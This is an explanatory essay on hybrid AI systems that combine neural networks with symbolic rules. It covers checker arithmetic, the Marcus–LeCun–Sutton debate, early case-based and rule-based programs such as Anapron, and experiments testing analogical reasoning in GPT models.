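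With the 20% model, the system answers more problems using the flawed checker than it would with a perfect one, but it solves only 78% instead of 89%, because it sometimes stops at a wrong answer before it reaches a right one. The 1% model fares far worse. For 83% of its accepted answers to be right, the checker would have to pass only about 0.2% of wrong answers, making it 25 times as strict. Similarly, most positive results from a decent medical test for a rare disease are false alarms. A checker that is good enough for easy problems may be close to useless for the hard ones, where designers most want help.

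Rejecting right answers is a milder fault than accepting wrong ones. If the checker rejected half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, ten attempts by the model that is right 20% of the time would still solve 65% of problems, with no wrong answers accepted. A strict checker therefore makes sense for a system that has to be reliable.

Even a perfect checker is little use if the proposer almost never finds a right answer. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver on the principle that a machine can solve by search any problem whose solutions it can check. According to LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, they missed that the number of candidates usually grows too fast. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In the arithmetic above, a proposer with a 1% chance per attempt needs 69 attempts to have an even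 chance of success, and one with a one-in-a-million chance needs about 693,000. Chess and Go programs cope by using one learned component to score possible moves, so that they explore only those that look best, and another to evaluate the results. The resemblance-based half of a hybrid matters as much as the other half because it determines whether the search ends in a reasonable time.

Good checkers exist mainly for formal work. LeCun and Manyika note that a system can rate its own output by running a program or checking a proof, but that most other answers need a human to judge them. Even a proof that passes the check may rest on a formal statement that mistranslates what the user meant.

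### Faithful translations and the choice between two answers

The expressions (3 − 2) − 1 and 3 − (2 − 1) differ only in where the brackets go, but the first equals 0 and the second equals 2. Browning and LeCun use the pair in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* to show how exact symbolic work has to be. The pair also shows how a system can go wrong when a language model translates a question for a solver. If someone asks for the result of taking 1 from 2 and then taking that from 3, the model might write the first expression instead of the second, and the solver would correctly return 0 for it when the answer to the question is 2.

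The solver's guarantee covers only the step from the formal statement to the answer. The answer to the original question is guaranteed only if the translation is faithful, and no rule of logic can establish that, because the original is in ordinary language. Small error rates add up. If a policy has ten clauses and a model translates each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, the whole translation is faithful about 60% of the time. For a query that depends on only two clauses, the relevant translation would be faithful about 90% of the time. But the solver's output doesn't show which answers are wrong, and the formal derivation may make a wrong answer look more trustworthy than a language model's guess.

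Gaps and errors in a translation have different effects, and the effect of a gap depends on the default the designer chooses. If the model leaves out a clause, the solver may derive no answer, which only reduces how many questions the system answers. But if the system refuses by default any request that no rule grants, the same gap produces a wrong refusal.

If the policy is translated once, a person can inspect the result, but any error that survives will recur in every answer that depends on it. This probably happened with the income-tax questions in the experiment by Nair and colleagues. Translating the policy again for each question makes the errors vary between answers, and the system can then translate twice and answer only when the two versions agree. If each translation is faithful 90% of the time, independently, both are faithful 81% of the time, and most errors show up as disagreements.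 However, two translations by the same model are unlikely to be independent, and this check would miss a misreading they share.

Routing raises another difficulty, because the separate scores of a language model and a solver are a very poor guide to how many problems they could solve together. Suppose the language model solves 40% of a set of problems and the solver 35%. If their successes are independent, both fail on 0.6 × 0.65 = 39% of the problems, so at least one succeeds on 61%. If the language model can solve every problem the solver can, the total stays at 40%. If their successes never overlap, the total is 75%. There is some reason to expect analogy and logic to fail on different problems, though some problems are hard for both. Strange wording that misleads a language model makes no difference to a solver with the right formula, and a missing rule that stops the solver may not affect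 the language model.

Reaching 61% also requires a way to pick the right answer when the two methods disagree. In the independent case, both methods are right on 14% of the problems and exactly one is right on 47%. Choosing at random gives 14% plus half of 47%, or 37.5%, which is worse than using the language model alone. To beat the language model, the system has to choose correctly on more than about 55% of the problems where only one method is right. If it chooses correctly on 80% of them, it reaches about 52%, well short of 61%.

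A sound solver removes the difficulty if it returns an answer only when it can derive one. The system can then accept the solver's answer when there is one and use the language model's otherwise, without having to judge which to trust. That gives 35% plus 40% of the remaining 65%, or 61%. A hybrid can therefore keep both the reliability of logic and the coverage of the other method, provided that the translation is faithful and the solver gives no answer it cannot derive.

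### Whether designers should build the rules in

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has spent much of his career arguing for systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, now usually called neurosymbolic AI. In a 2022 essay in Noema, he argues that networks perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, whereas an operation such as multiplication works the same way on any numbers. He also argues that a little built-in structure can make learning much more efficient. One of his examples is the convolutional network, the design that made LeCun famous, whose wiring limits in advance how it can learn from images. Another is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which uses carefully constructed representations of molecular biology.

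Marcus's main evidence at the time was that Minerva, then one of the strongest mathematical language models, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. That evidence is now badly outdated. In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, treated language models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as common knowledge.

Marcus was answering an essay by Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The essay raised several objections to adding a symbolic module to a network, and the most technical concerns training. Developers train a network by slightly adjusting its weights in whichever direction reduces its errors, which requires that a tiny change in a weight make a tiny, measurable change in the output. In a module that applies strict rules, a small change in the input usually has no effect on the output and occasionally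 reverses it, so the signal that guides learning cannot pass back through the module.

Marcus replied that symbols alone do not rule out training of this kind. LeCun's later remarks also contain a reply. When a checker can rate programs or proofs, developers can use its ratings as rewards to train the model to produce more of what passes, and no signal has to travel through the checker. The objection is strong against a rule module in the middle of a network but barely applies to a checker at the end.

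Browning and LeCun also argued that forcing all reasoning through a symbolic module would create a bottleneck, cutting off one of the best things about deep learning, its ability to find solutions that no programmer thought of. This seems right about systems in which every answer must come through a solver. But in the routing example above, 26 of the 61 percentage points come from problems that the solver never settles, and in propose-and-check the model can suggest any solution.

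Their argument from past results is harder to assess. They wrote that researchers had worked on hybrids since the 1980s, often with much worse results than plain neural networks, and that people who predicted deep learning would hit a wall had been wrong every time. Marcus called this a weak induction and compared it to betting that start-up valuations will keep rising because they always have. His logic was correct, but the optimists' forecast about language models has held up far better than his multiplication example suggested it would.

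These exchanges also reflected a disagreement about where symbols come from. Browning and LeCun held that people learn to use symbols much as they learn to use maps, and that a network can learn this too. Marcus thought that something in the mind is probably innate, partly because infants in his laboratory picked up abstract patterns and extended them to new examples. He granted that symbol manipulation might be learnable, but argued that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because whether a system has a mechanism is a separate question from how it acquired it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that people's ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly had been among the strongest evidence for symbolic minds. Neural networks now show similar abilities, which weakens the behavioural argument for symbolic minds.

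A more sweeping objection comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from seventy years of AI research that built-in knowledge repeatedly helped at first and then held progress back, while the falling cost of computing favoured search and learning, the two methods that can use any amount of computing. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

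How strongly Sutton's argument counts against a hybrid depends on what the designer builds in. He objects to programs that contain what people have discovered about a subject. Search is one of the two methods he favours, and it needs some way to judge candidates. A system that proposes proofs, checks them in Lean and learns from the results fits his argument fairly well, because the checker contains rules of proof but no advice on how to find a proof. His objection would clearly apply to a system that contains experts' rules of thumb for diagnosing machine faults.

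The same objection does not apply to tax rules and refund policies, because legislatures and shops set them, and no amount of learning will find better ones for deciding what somebody owes. These rules resemble the legal moves in chess, which were also built into Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov.

Sutton has since applied the argument to language models. In the interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add experience afterwards, Sutton conceded that they could in principle, but said that in practice people who begin with human knowledge become attached to it and lose to methods that scale. He treated mathematics as a special case because a system there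 can have a definite goal, finding the proof, whereas in the physical world it has to learn the consequences of actions by observing them. This suggests that formal checkers will be most useful to hybrids in mathematics and programming, and that elsewhere the nearest equivalent is to try an action and observe the result.

LeCun has moved closer to the hybrid camp than his earlier remarks would suggest. He told Manyika that an intelligent machine needs one component to check whether a proposed output is good and another to search for the best one, which is nearly propose-and-check. He considers it a very primitive kind of search when language models generate many strings of words and rate them. He thinks the search should instead run in an abstract, continuous space where the system can predict the results of its actions. Marcus had already pointed out in Noema that LeCun's proposed design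 has six built-in modules, including a hard-wired one that computes how uncomfortable the system is. Neither man objects to building in some structure, but they disagree about whether it should include logical rules. If LeCun's checking component uses a numerical score instead of a rule, its checks will presumably be only as reliable as that score.

### One network or separate parts

Some researchers want a single system with both abilities instead of two connected parts. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a Communications of the ACM article from about 2022, Asim Munawar, who directed neurosymbolic research at IBM, said that systems in which separate neural and symbolic components communicate are the wrong approach. IBM had instead worked on what it calls logical neural networks, in which the same structure is both the network and the set of rules. Munawar compared this to light being both a wave and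 a particle. Developers can train such a network, and it can learn rules that nobody gave it.

This design loses no information between parts because nothing has to pass between them. But training that can add rules can also add wrong ones, and no independent part remains to catch them. Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, illustrated the problem to the same magazine with a bank transfer, in which whatever leaves one account must appear in another. He wants that to hold even if the bank's software contains neural networks. A separate check on every transaction can enforce this rule without anyone understanding the network. If the rule is instead encoded in the network's trainable weights, someone has to show that training left it intact.

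Chaudhuri's group has also tried the reverse arrangement, in which a neural network adjusts the result of a conventional control program. He reported that this learned more reliably, and from fewer examples, than the control program alone. The rules narrow the network's search but do not check its output, so they may improve its performance without guaranteeing anything about it.

It has since become harder to tell a single network from a system with two parts. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that OpenAI and xAI were moving toward hybrid designs without admitting it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI model builds symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar puzzles as it works on them. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the puzzle test, reported that in one puzzle the model recorded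 the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms in compact notation, and worked out which control did what.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to use symbols through training, which Marcus had thought possible but unlikely and Browning and LeCun had predicted. It's weaker evidence for a hybrid in the strict sense because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the same network writes the notes, reads them and draws conclusions from them, so no separate part rules out false steps. Marcus says the key question is how robust the ability is, and adds that little is known about how the system works.

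d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, would rather not depend on the answer. He argues that formal reasoning can supply the reliability that current systems lack, and that smaller models which reuse symbolic knowledge are a better route than ever more computing power and training by reward. The arithmetic above supports him where somebody can write the knowledge down correctly, and gives him much less help where a model has to extract it from ordinary language.

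Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, rejected the terms of the whole debate in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a post of 17 November 2008. MinibearRex (2012), who reintroduced it on the forum LessWrong, summarised its argument that logic and neural networks are just two of many possible designs. Yudkowsky was attacking the idea that if one approach has failed to produce general intelligence, its supposed opposite must be the answer. He argued that the failure of one design is almost no evidence for another, and he was equally critical of people who try to escape the choice by proposing a mixture of the two. His counterexample was the Bayesian network, the same kind of program that Gigerenzer and Regier had used in 1996 to blur the line between Sloman's two systems of reasoning. It runs in parallel and handles uncertainty, as neural networks do, and its results can follow provably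 from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky insisted that it is a different design with its own properties, rather than a combination of the other two designs' advantages.

This objection applies to part of Minsky's essay, because he argues from the failures of both pure approaches that a mixture is needed. It does not apply to the sound solver with a language model behind it, because the argument for that design depends on which problems each method solves and how often the translation is right. A designer can measure both on a few hundred examples before deciding whether to build the system.

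## Early programs that combined past cases with rules

Between 1971 and the 2000s, researchers wrote a series of programs that reasoned from both past cases and rules. If rules checked every step, a wrong analogy only wasted time, but if the cases supplied knowledge that the rules lacked, it could lead to a wrong answer. Golding and Rosenbloom (1995), in *Improving Accuracy by Combining Rule-based and Case-based Reasoning*, draw a similar distinction among the programs of their day. Cases that record how a program applied its own rules mainly make it faster, while cases from an independent source can also make it more accurate.

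### Analogies that narrow a search

Robert Kling's ZORBA used analogy to help a program prove theorems. A theorem prover starts with a set of axioms and searches for a chain of inferences that ends in the theorem. In *Reasoning by Analogy as an Aid to Heuristic Theorem Proving*, Kling (1971) noted that such programs slow down badly when they have far more axioms than the problem needs. As a rough illustration, if a proof takes five steps and the prover can choose among 100 axioms at each step, there are ten billion sequences to try, compared with 100,000 if it has only ten axioms. ZORBA picked the axioms by analogy with a theorem already proved.

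Suppose there is a proof that the overlap of two abelian groups is itself an abelian group, and the new theorem says the same about commutative rings. (A group has one operation, such as addition, while a ring has two, such as addition and multiplication.) ZORBA then works as follows:

1. The user chooses the proved theorem and supplies its proof, along with descriptions of the kinds of thing each term applies to.
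2. ZORBA matches the terms of the two theorems, for example "group" with "ring".
3. It takes the axioms that the old proof used, finds their counterparts under this matching, and gives only those to a separate theorem prover, QA3.
4. If QA3 finds no proof, ZORBA loosens the matching, which lets in more axioms, and QA3 tries again.

QA3 does all of the deduction, and every axiom it receives was already in the stock, so a bad analogy cannot lead it to a false theorem. But a bad analogy can leave out an axiom that the proof needs. Melis (1996) points out in *When to Prove Theorems by Analogy* that surplus axioms make the search explode, but a missing one prevents any proof. For example, a theorem about rings may depend on the distributive law, which connects the two operations and has no counterpart in a proof about groups. Looser matching can bring the law back in, but it also enlarges the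 search.

*A Paradigm for Reasoning by Analogy* (Kling, 1971) reported preliminary experiments with ZORBA, which Kling believed was the first system to work out an analogy and use it to speed up a problem solver. The user had to pick the earlier theorem, and finding a useful source is often the hard part of reasoning by analogy. ZORBA also discarded the order in which the old proof used its axioms, so QA3 had to rediscover the structure of a proof that might have been almost identical.

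In 1977 Munyer proposed a system that would store each step of an old proof as a move from one formula to another. When a new formula roughly matches the start of a stored move, the system writes down the corresponding result with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, which is lower for looser matches. For example, applying the move from a + b to b + a by analogy to a − b gives b − a, which is not equal to a − b. The output is only a plan, a chain of intermediate goals with small gaps between them. A conventional prover then has to verify each gap, and it would reject the step from a − b to b − a.

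Munyer's system used a propose-and-check method decades before language models. Munyer held that a solution has to be rigorous but the way of finding it does not. The proposer was the weak point because its matching procedure could find some match between any two formulas, so the system relied on certainty estimates to limit bad suggestions. Some of the choices behind the matching had no evident justification except that they worked on the problems Munyer had tried.

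Manuela Veloso's planner, PRODIGY/ANALOGY (1992), reuses plans from problems it has already solved. Without stored cases, the PRODIGY planner searches for a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a goal, and it can use an action only when that action's conditions hold. Veloso's version stores each plan it finds together with the reasons for each choice, including why it dropped the alternatives. When it later gets a similar problem, it goes through the stored decisions and tests whether each reason still holds. Suppose a stored plan sent a parcel by air because the destination was in another city. The planner repeats that choice for a new parcel going to another city, but if the destination is across town, the reason no longer holds and the planner returns to ordinary search at that point.

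The planner therefore alternates between replay and search within a single problem. It still checks every action's conditions, so replaying an unsuitable plan wastes time but does not produce an impossible plan. Veloso tested it on 1,000 problems about moving packages by truck and plane. Plain search solved fewer than half within its time limit, and the planner solved many more when it could replay earlier plans. The problems came from a single artificial domain in which most deliveries resemble one another, which is close to ideal for replay.

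Golding and Rosenbloom put Veloso's planner in the same group as CASEY, a 1988 program that diagnosed heart failure. CASEY had a complete but slow causal model of the heart, and it first tried to adapt the diagnosis of a similar earlier patient. When it could, it usually reached the same diagnosis as the model and ran about a hundred times faster.

### Precedents that interpret a legal rule

Edwina Rissland and David Skalak's program CABARET (1991) used past cases to work out what a rule means. It dealt with the US tax deduction for home offices. Among other conditions, the taxpayer must use the space exclusively and regularly for business, and often it must be the principal place of business. Logic can combine these conditions, but the statute doesn't specify how much time spent working in a room makes it the principal place of business for, say, a philosophy professor who teaches on campus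 and writes at home. Courts have settled such questions case by case.

CABARET had a rule-based reasoner and a case-based reasoner, each able to work alone. A controller monitored the results of both and used heuristics to choose the next step. When a rule fired and its conclusion hurt the side the program was arguing for, one heuristic had the case-based reasoner look for precedents that discredited the rule. In a near miss, where all but one of a rule's conditions held, another heuristic had it look for precedents that supported applying the rule anyway. Minsky's complaint that a logical rule is no help in a near miss applies only to a statute without its precedents.

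Other legal programs of the time switched between rules and cases differently. GREBE used cases to give concrete meaning to abstract conditions in rules, and used rules to fill in partial matches between cases. IKBALS II began with rules and turned to cases only when it reached a vague term that no further rule explained.

These programs gathered arguments for a position but did not decide who should win. As Golding and Rosenbloom note, they could report what the rules and the cases supported without settling conflicts between them. This suits a lawyer, who needs the best arguments on each side, but it also meant nobody could score the programs by the share of cases they got right. Rissland and Skalak instead showed how CABARET worked through actual tax disputes. Somebody also had to read each precedent and record its facts under fixed headings, so the program could compare cases only on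 features its designers had thought of.

### How Anapron pronounces "Keidel"

*Improving Rule-Based Systems Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Golding and Rosenbloom, 1991) describes Anapron, a program that uses a surname's spelling to work out how an American would pronounce it. Surnames come from many languages, so pronunciation rules are useful but have many exceptions. The program had 619 rules for turning letters into sounds and 29 for placing stress, mostly from an existing speech system and introductory grammars of French, German, Italian and Spanish. Its cases were 5,000 surnames with their pronunciations.

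Before it handles any new name, Anapron applies its rules to all of the stored ones. Whenever a rule gives the right sound for a name, the program files the name under that rule as a success, and otherwise as a failure. It can then find exceptions quickly, because the failures of a rule are already listed beside it. For the name "Keidel", it proceeds as follows:

1. **Language.** The name could be German or have no particular origin, so the program keeps both possibilities and works out a pronunciation for each.
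2. **Rules.** Under the German reading, the rules give *k* its usual sound, *ei* the sound in "my", and *d* and *l* their usual sounds. For the second *e* they give the default German sound, roughly as in "they". By the rules alone, the name would come out as "ky-DALE".
3. **Search for exceptions.** Before it applies each rule, the program looks for a similar name among that rule's failures. It finds nothing convincing for *k*, *ei*, *d* or *l*. For the second *e* it finds "Vogel", where the *e* sounds as in "bell", with a similarity score of 0.73.
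4. **Test of the analogy.** The program writes down what "Vogel" and "Keidel" have in common around that letter and turns it into a provisional rule: German names with these features take the short *e*. Seven stored names fit the description (Edelbrock, Fogel, Geibel, Logel, Schnabel, Speidel and Vogel), and all seven have the short *e*. The analogy passes the test and overrides the rule.
5. **Choice of language.** The program now has "ky-DELL" as the German reading and "KEE-dell" as the other. It compares the steps behind each with names in which the same rules succeeded. On letter sounds the German reading scores 0.76 and the other 0.56, partly because the best support for reading *ei* as "ee" is "Reid", which looks little like "Keidel" overall. The program answers "ky-DELL".

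In the fourth step, Anapron builds something close to a determination rule. It forms a hypothesis that the features two names share determine their pronunciation, then tests it against its other cases. The result is only a well-supported generalization, but the test will usually reject an analogy based on a coincidence between two names.

Anapron also calculates a significance score, 1 minus the probability of doing this well by chance, which was 0.71 for the Vogel analogy. That is low for seven successes out of seven. The calculation leaves out "Vogel" itself, because the provisional rule had to fit it, and the other six successes have a combined probability of 0.29 only if each had about an 81% chance of being right. The default German rule that the analogy corrected was therefore rather poor, since roughly four in five of the stored names to which the program had applied it took the short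 *e* anyway.

### What the rules and the cases each contributed

Golding and Rosenbloom (1994), in *The Evaluation of Anapron*, described three sets of experiments on the program, and one of them removed its parts. They ran it on 400 surnames that were not among its stored cases, 100 at each of four levels of rarity, and varied how many rules and cases it had. These are the percentages of names that it pronounced acceptably:

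| | No stored names | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default rules only** | 19 | 27 | 36 |
| **One third of the other rules** | 33 | 39 | 47 |
| **Two thirds of the other rules** | 46 | 54 | 59 |
| **All rules** | 56 | 65 | 68 |

The program scored 56% with rules alone, 36% with cases alone, and 68% with both. Even the "cases alone" version kept 137 letter rules and 16 stress rules as defaults, without which it could not have produced a complete pronunciation for some names.

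Cases added 12 points to the full set of rules, and nine of those came from the first 1,000 stored names. Cases also partly made up for missing rules. With a third of the non-default rules removed, the program with 5,000 names scored 59%, slightly better than the full set without any names. But the cases helped less as the rules improved, adding 17 points to the default rules and 12 to the full set.

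Rules also saved time. With 5,000 names stored, the program took 10.2 seconds per name with the defaults and 7.2 seconds with all the rules, because better rules leave fewer failures to search through. Rules alone took 1.3 seconds per name.

Anapron seems to have accepted too few analogies. In a separate check on 1,000 names, Golding found that it missed helpful analogies much more often than it accepted harmful ones. Rarer names had fewer very close analogies, but about as many ordinary ones.

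Golding and Rosenbloom also compared Anapron with other systems by having 14 listeners rate pronunciations of 400 names. The same speech synthesizer read out every pronunciation so that listeners could not tell which system had produced it. They accepted 86% of Anapron's pronunciations, compared with 89% to 93% for three commercial systems and 93% for two people. Two versions of NETtalk, a neural network that learned from the same 5,000 names, scored 67% and 78%. Each commercial system relied on a single source of knowledge, either carefully tuned rules or, in one case, a dictionary of more than 40,000 names, but still outperformed Anapron's combination of mediocre rules and a modest set of cases.

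### Other ways to settle a disagreement

Anapron needs many cases to test its analogies on, but other programs of the period settled conflicts between rules and cases without such a test. CELIA, which learned car repair by predicting what an expert mechanic would do next, used a similar past repair whenever it found one and general knowledge otherwise. This made sense for CELIA because its cases came from experts, while its general knowledge was a novice's. DANIEL, a legal program, weighed the binding force of each argument and the vagueness of the terms in the rule.

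For numerical answers, Quinlan (1993) avoided the choice by adding the two together. Let S be the most similar past case, A(S) its known answer, T the new problem, and M a general model that can estimate an answer for any case. The combined estimate is:

A(S) + (M(T) − M(S))

Suppose the most similar car sold for $3,500, and the model estimates $3,600 for that car and $3,900 for the new one. The method adds the $300 difference between the estimates to the actual price, giving $3,800. Any error the model makes equally on both cars cancels out. The method needs no knowledge of the subject beyond the model, but it works only where subtracting one answer from another makes sense.

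### Rules and similarity in linked networks

Ron Sun's CONSYDERR (1995) consists of two connected networks and stores no past cases. The upper network has a unit for each concept, and links between concepts represent rules, such as one from "western Texas" to "cattle country". The lower network has a unit for each feature, and each concept connects to the units for its own features. When someone asks about a concept, its unit activates its features in the lower network. Activation then spreads along the links within both networks, and the links in the lower one include copies of the rules. Finally, the features activate concepts in the upper network, which combines the results.

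Sun wanted to reproduce how people answer questions when they lack exact knowledge. In one conversation that psychologists recorded, someone was unsure whether the Chaco, a plain in South America, was cattle country. They reasoned that it was like western Texas, so in some sense it probably was. The upper network has no rule about the Chaco. But if "western Texas" has ten features and the Chaco shares seven of them, the Chaco activates "western Texas" at a strength of about 0.7, and the conclusion "cattle country" follows at a correspondingly lower strength.

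The same overlap handles inheritance. A poodle has all the features of a dog, so a rule about dogs applies to poodles at full strength. A rule about poodles applies only weakly to dogs in general, because a dog has only some of the features of a poodle.

This design can answer questions that almost match a rule, where a purely rule-based program would stop, and it gives an exact rule more weight than a resemblance. Its weakness is the one Davies and Russell found with the two Mustangs. The Chaco overlaps with western Texas to the same degree whatever the question, so unless the designer restricts which features count, the network concludes that the Chaco is English-speaking about as readily as that it is cattle country. Sun showed that the architecture could generate a range of common reasoning patterns from hand-picked features and links, but did not report how often it was right on new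 questions.

A 2004 system drew analogies and then filtered out errors like this one by deduction over an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. An ontology that recorded the languages of Paraguay, Bolivia and Argentina, and placed the Chaco in those countries, would rule out the conclusion about English. The filter removes only conclusions that contradict the ontology, so a wrong conclusion about cattle would pass if the ontology contained nothing about farming in the Chaco.

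### Small domains and authors as judges

All of these researchers tested their own programs on narrow subjects that people had prepared for the purpose. Most reported worked examples or time savings, but Quinlan measured prediction errors on several data sets for past cases alone, models alone and the two combined. Golding and Rosenbloom made the same three-way comparison for Anapron, but their accuracy figures depend on Golding's own judgment of which pronunciations were acceptable.

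Anapron's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 names, a difference of 12 points between two versions is about three and a half times the standard error. Bias in the judging is harder to exclude, but Golding stored each verdict and reused it whenever the same pronunciation came up, so the complete program could not get a better mark than a cut-down one for an identical answer. Anapron scored 68% here and 86% with the listeners, partly because Golding was a harsh judge and the listeners' test included names in Anapron's dictionary.

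It is much less clear how far cases would improve better rules. The strongest commercial system already satisfied listeners 93% of the time, and choosing the most popular pronunciation of each name from all the systems and people would have scored 97%. That leaves about four points for cases to add, not 12. Golding and Rosenbloom could not find out how many of those points a hybrid would gain, because the companies kept their rules and dictionaries private.

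## Experiments on analogy in language models

Anapron could compare surnames only on features its designers had chosen to record. A language model takes in ordinary text, and nobody tells it which features matter, so it might be able to draw analogies on any subject. Or it might be repeating patterns common in its training text. Researchers have tried to tell these two possibilities apart, mostly with small puzzles made of letters.

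### Letter strings and scrambled alphabets

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they notice that the last letter of abc was replaced by the next letter of the alphabet and make the same change to ijk. The change from abc to abd is the source of the analogy, ijk is the target, and the relation "next letter" carries over. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed these puzzles to study analogy in a setting that requires as little knowledge of the world as possible.

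If abc changes to abd, ijk could change to ijl, but it could also change to ijd, on the rule that the last letter always becomes d. Petersen and colleagues describe rules like this as literal but valid. Experimenters count only ijl as correct, so a score partly measures whether the solver prefers the same rule as most people.

A model can also get ijl without grasping the relation, because the letters i, j, k and l follow one another in a vast amount of text. To rule this out, experimenters invent an alphabet with the letters in a different order and print it above the puzzle. The relation "next letter" still makes sense, but familiarity with ordinary strings no longer helps. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used this order:

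xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Suppose that q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become?

1. Only the last letter of the source has changed, from v to m.
2. In the scrambled alphabet, m comes two places after v.
3. Two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet can't solve this puzzle, because m comes nine places before v and no letter comes nine places before f. The puzzle has a spacing of 2. With a spacing of 1, v would have become g, its immediate neighbour.

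### The claim for GPT-3 and the first replies

The dispute began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour the following year. They gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, with six kinds of change that later studies reused:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
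| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove redundant letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix alphabetic sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

Some puzzles added complications, such as a target with doubled letters or in reverse order. GPT-3 did better than the average student overall, and both did worse with more complications. GPT-3 also did well when the target was made of words, as in "cold cool warm", where the matching change gives "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training for it.

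Hodel and West objected that letter-string puzzles appear on the web, so nobody could show that they were new to GPT-3. They tested GPT-3 and 121 students on the scrambled alphabet with a spacing of 2. The students' accuracy stayed high. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six changes, but it did about as well as before on removing a redundant letter and on sorting. Those two use only letters already in the target, which may explain the difference.

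Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of the letter-string experiment. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, and in some puzzles replaced the letters with symbols. On puzzles with no added complication, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones.

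The human advantage was much smaller on harder puzzles. With three added complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. The finding that people, unlike models, reason robustly therefore applies mainly to the simplest puzzles.

Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in number grids. Each grid has three rows of three cells, and the solver has to fill in the blank:

[2] [2] [2]
[5] [5] [5]
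[6] [6] [ ]

Webb and colleagues had invented these grids for their study, so the grids were new to GPT-3, which beat the students on them. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the grid results with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with public weights. Lewis and Mitchell then moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either. One plausible explanation is that a blank in the last cell turns the puzzle into continuing a text, which language models are trained to do. The blank's position should not matter to a solver who has worked out the rule for the rows.

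### The reply, and what counting has to do with it

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that solving a scrambled puzzle requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet. This takes precise counting, which language models were known to do badly. The models might be good at analogy and fail only at the counting.

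They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Plain GPT-4 got 21.7% of the scrambled puzzles right, while the version with code did about as well as people. When told not to run code, that same version got 22.5%, so the gain came from running code, not from some other difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps before answering helped a little, but it still did much worse than people.

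Doing "about as well as people" is a modest standard on these puzzles. In an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), GPT-4 with code made 50 errors on 120 puzzles, so it got 58% right. Many of the answers marked wrong still followed a valid rule. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the task is to change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting the letters by the scrambled alphabet gives j r q a h, the official answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors were of this type, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

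Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. Finding the letter after b in the scrambled alphabet doesn't require knowing that b is sixth, and Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the puzzles so that arithmetic on letters would play no part. The models also seemed able to follow the order of the new alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came after a given one, it was always right, even for letters that had moved. When they asked which letter came before, it was right 97% of the time.

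Webb and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. So GPT-4 could apply "next letter" when told the relation, but it could not reliably recognise the relation from a pair of letters. Solving an analogy requires finding the relation in the source and then applying it to the target.

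Whether this failure counts as bad counting or bad analogy depends on the spacing. At a spacing of 2, a solver has to measure a gap, so calling the failure a counting problem seems fair. At a spacing of 1, it only has to notice that one letter comes straight after another in a list it has just read. The puzzle tests that relation, and Lewis and Mitchell's uncomplicated puzzles all used a spacing of 1, so their side of the argument looks stronger for those puzzles.

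### Whether the model or a small hybrid solved the puzzles

GPT-4 with code is a hybrid system in the sense used here. The language model guesses what the source and target have in common, and a Python interpreter runs the code, following its explicit instructions exactly. Webb and colleagues showed what each part contributes by removing the interpreter, after which the system lost most of its accuracy.

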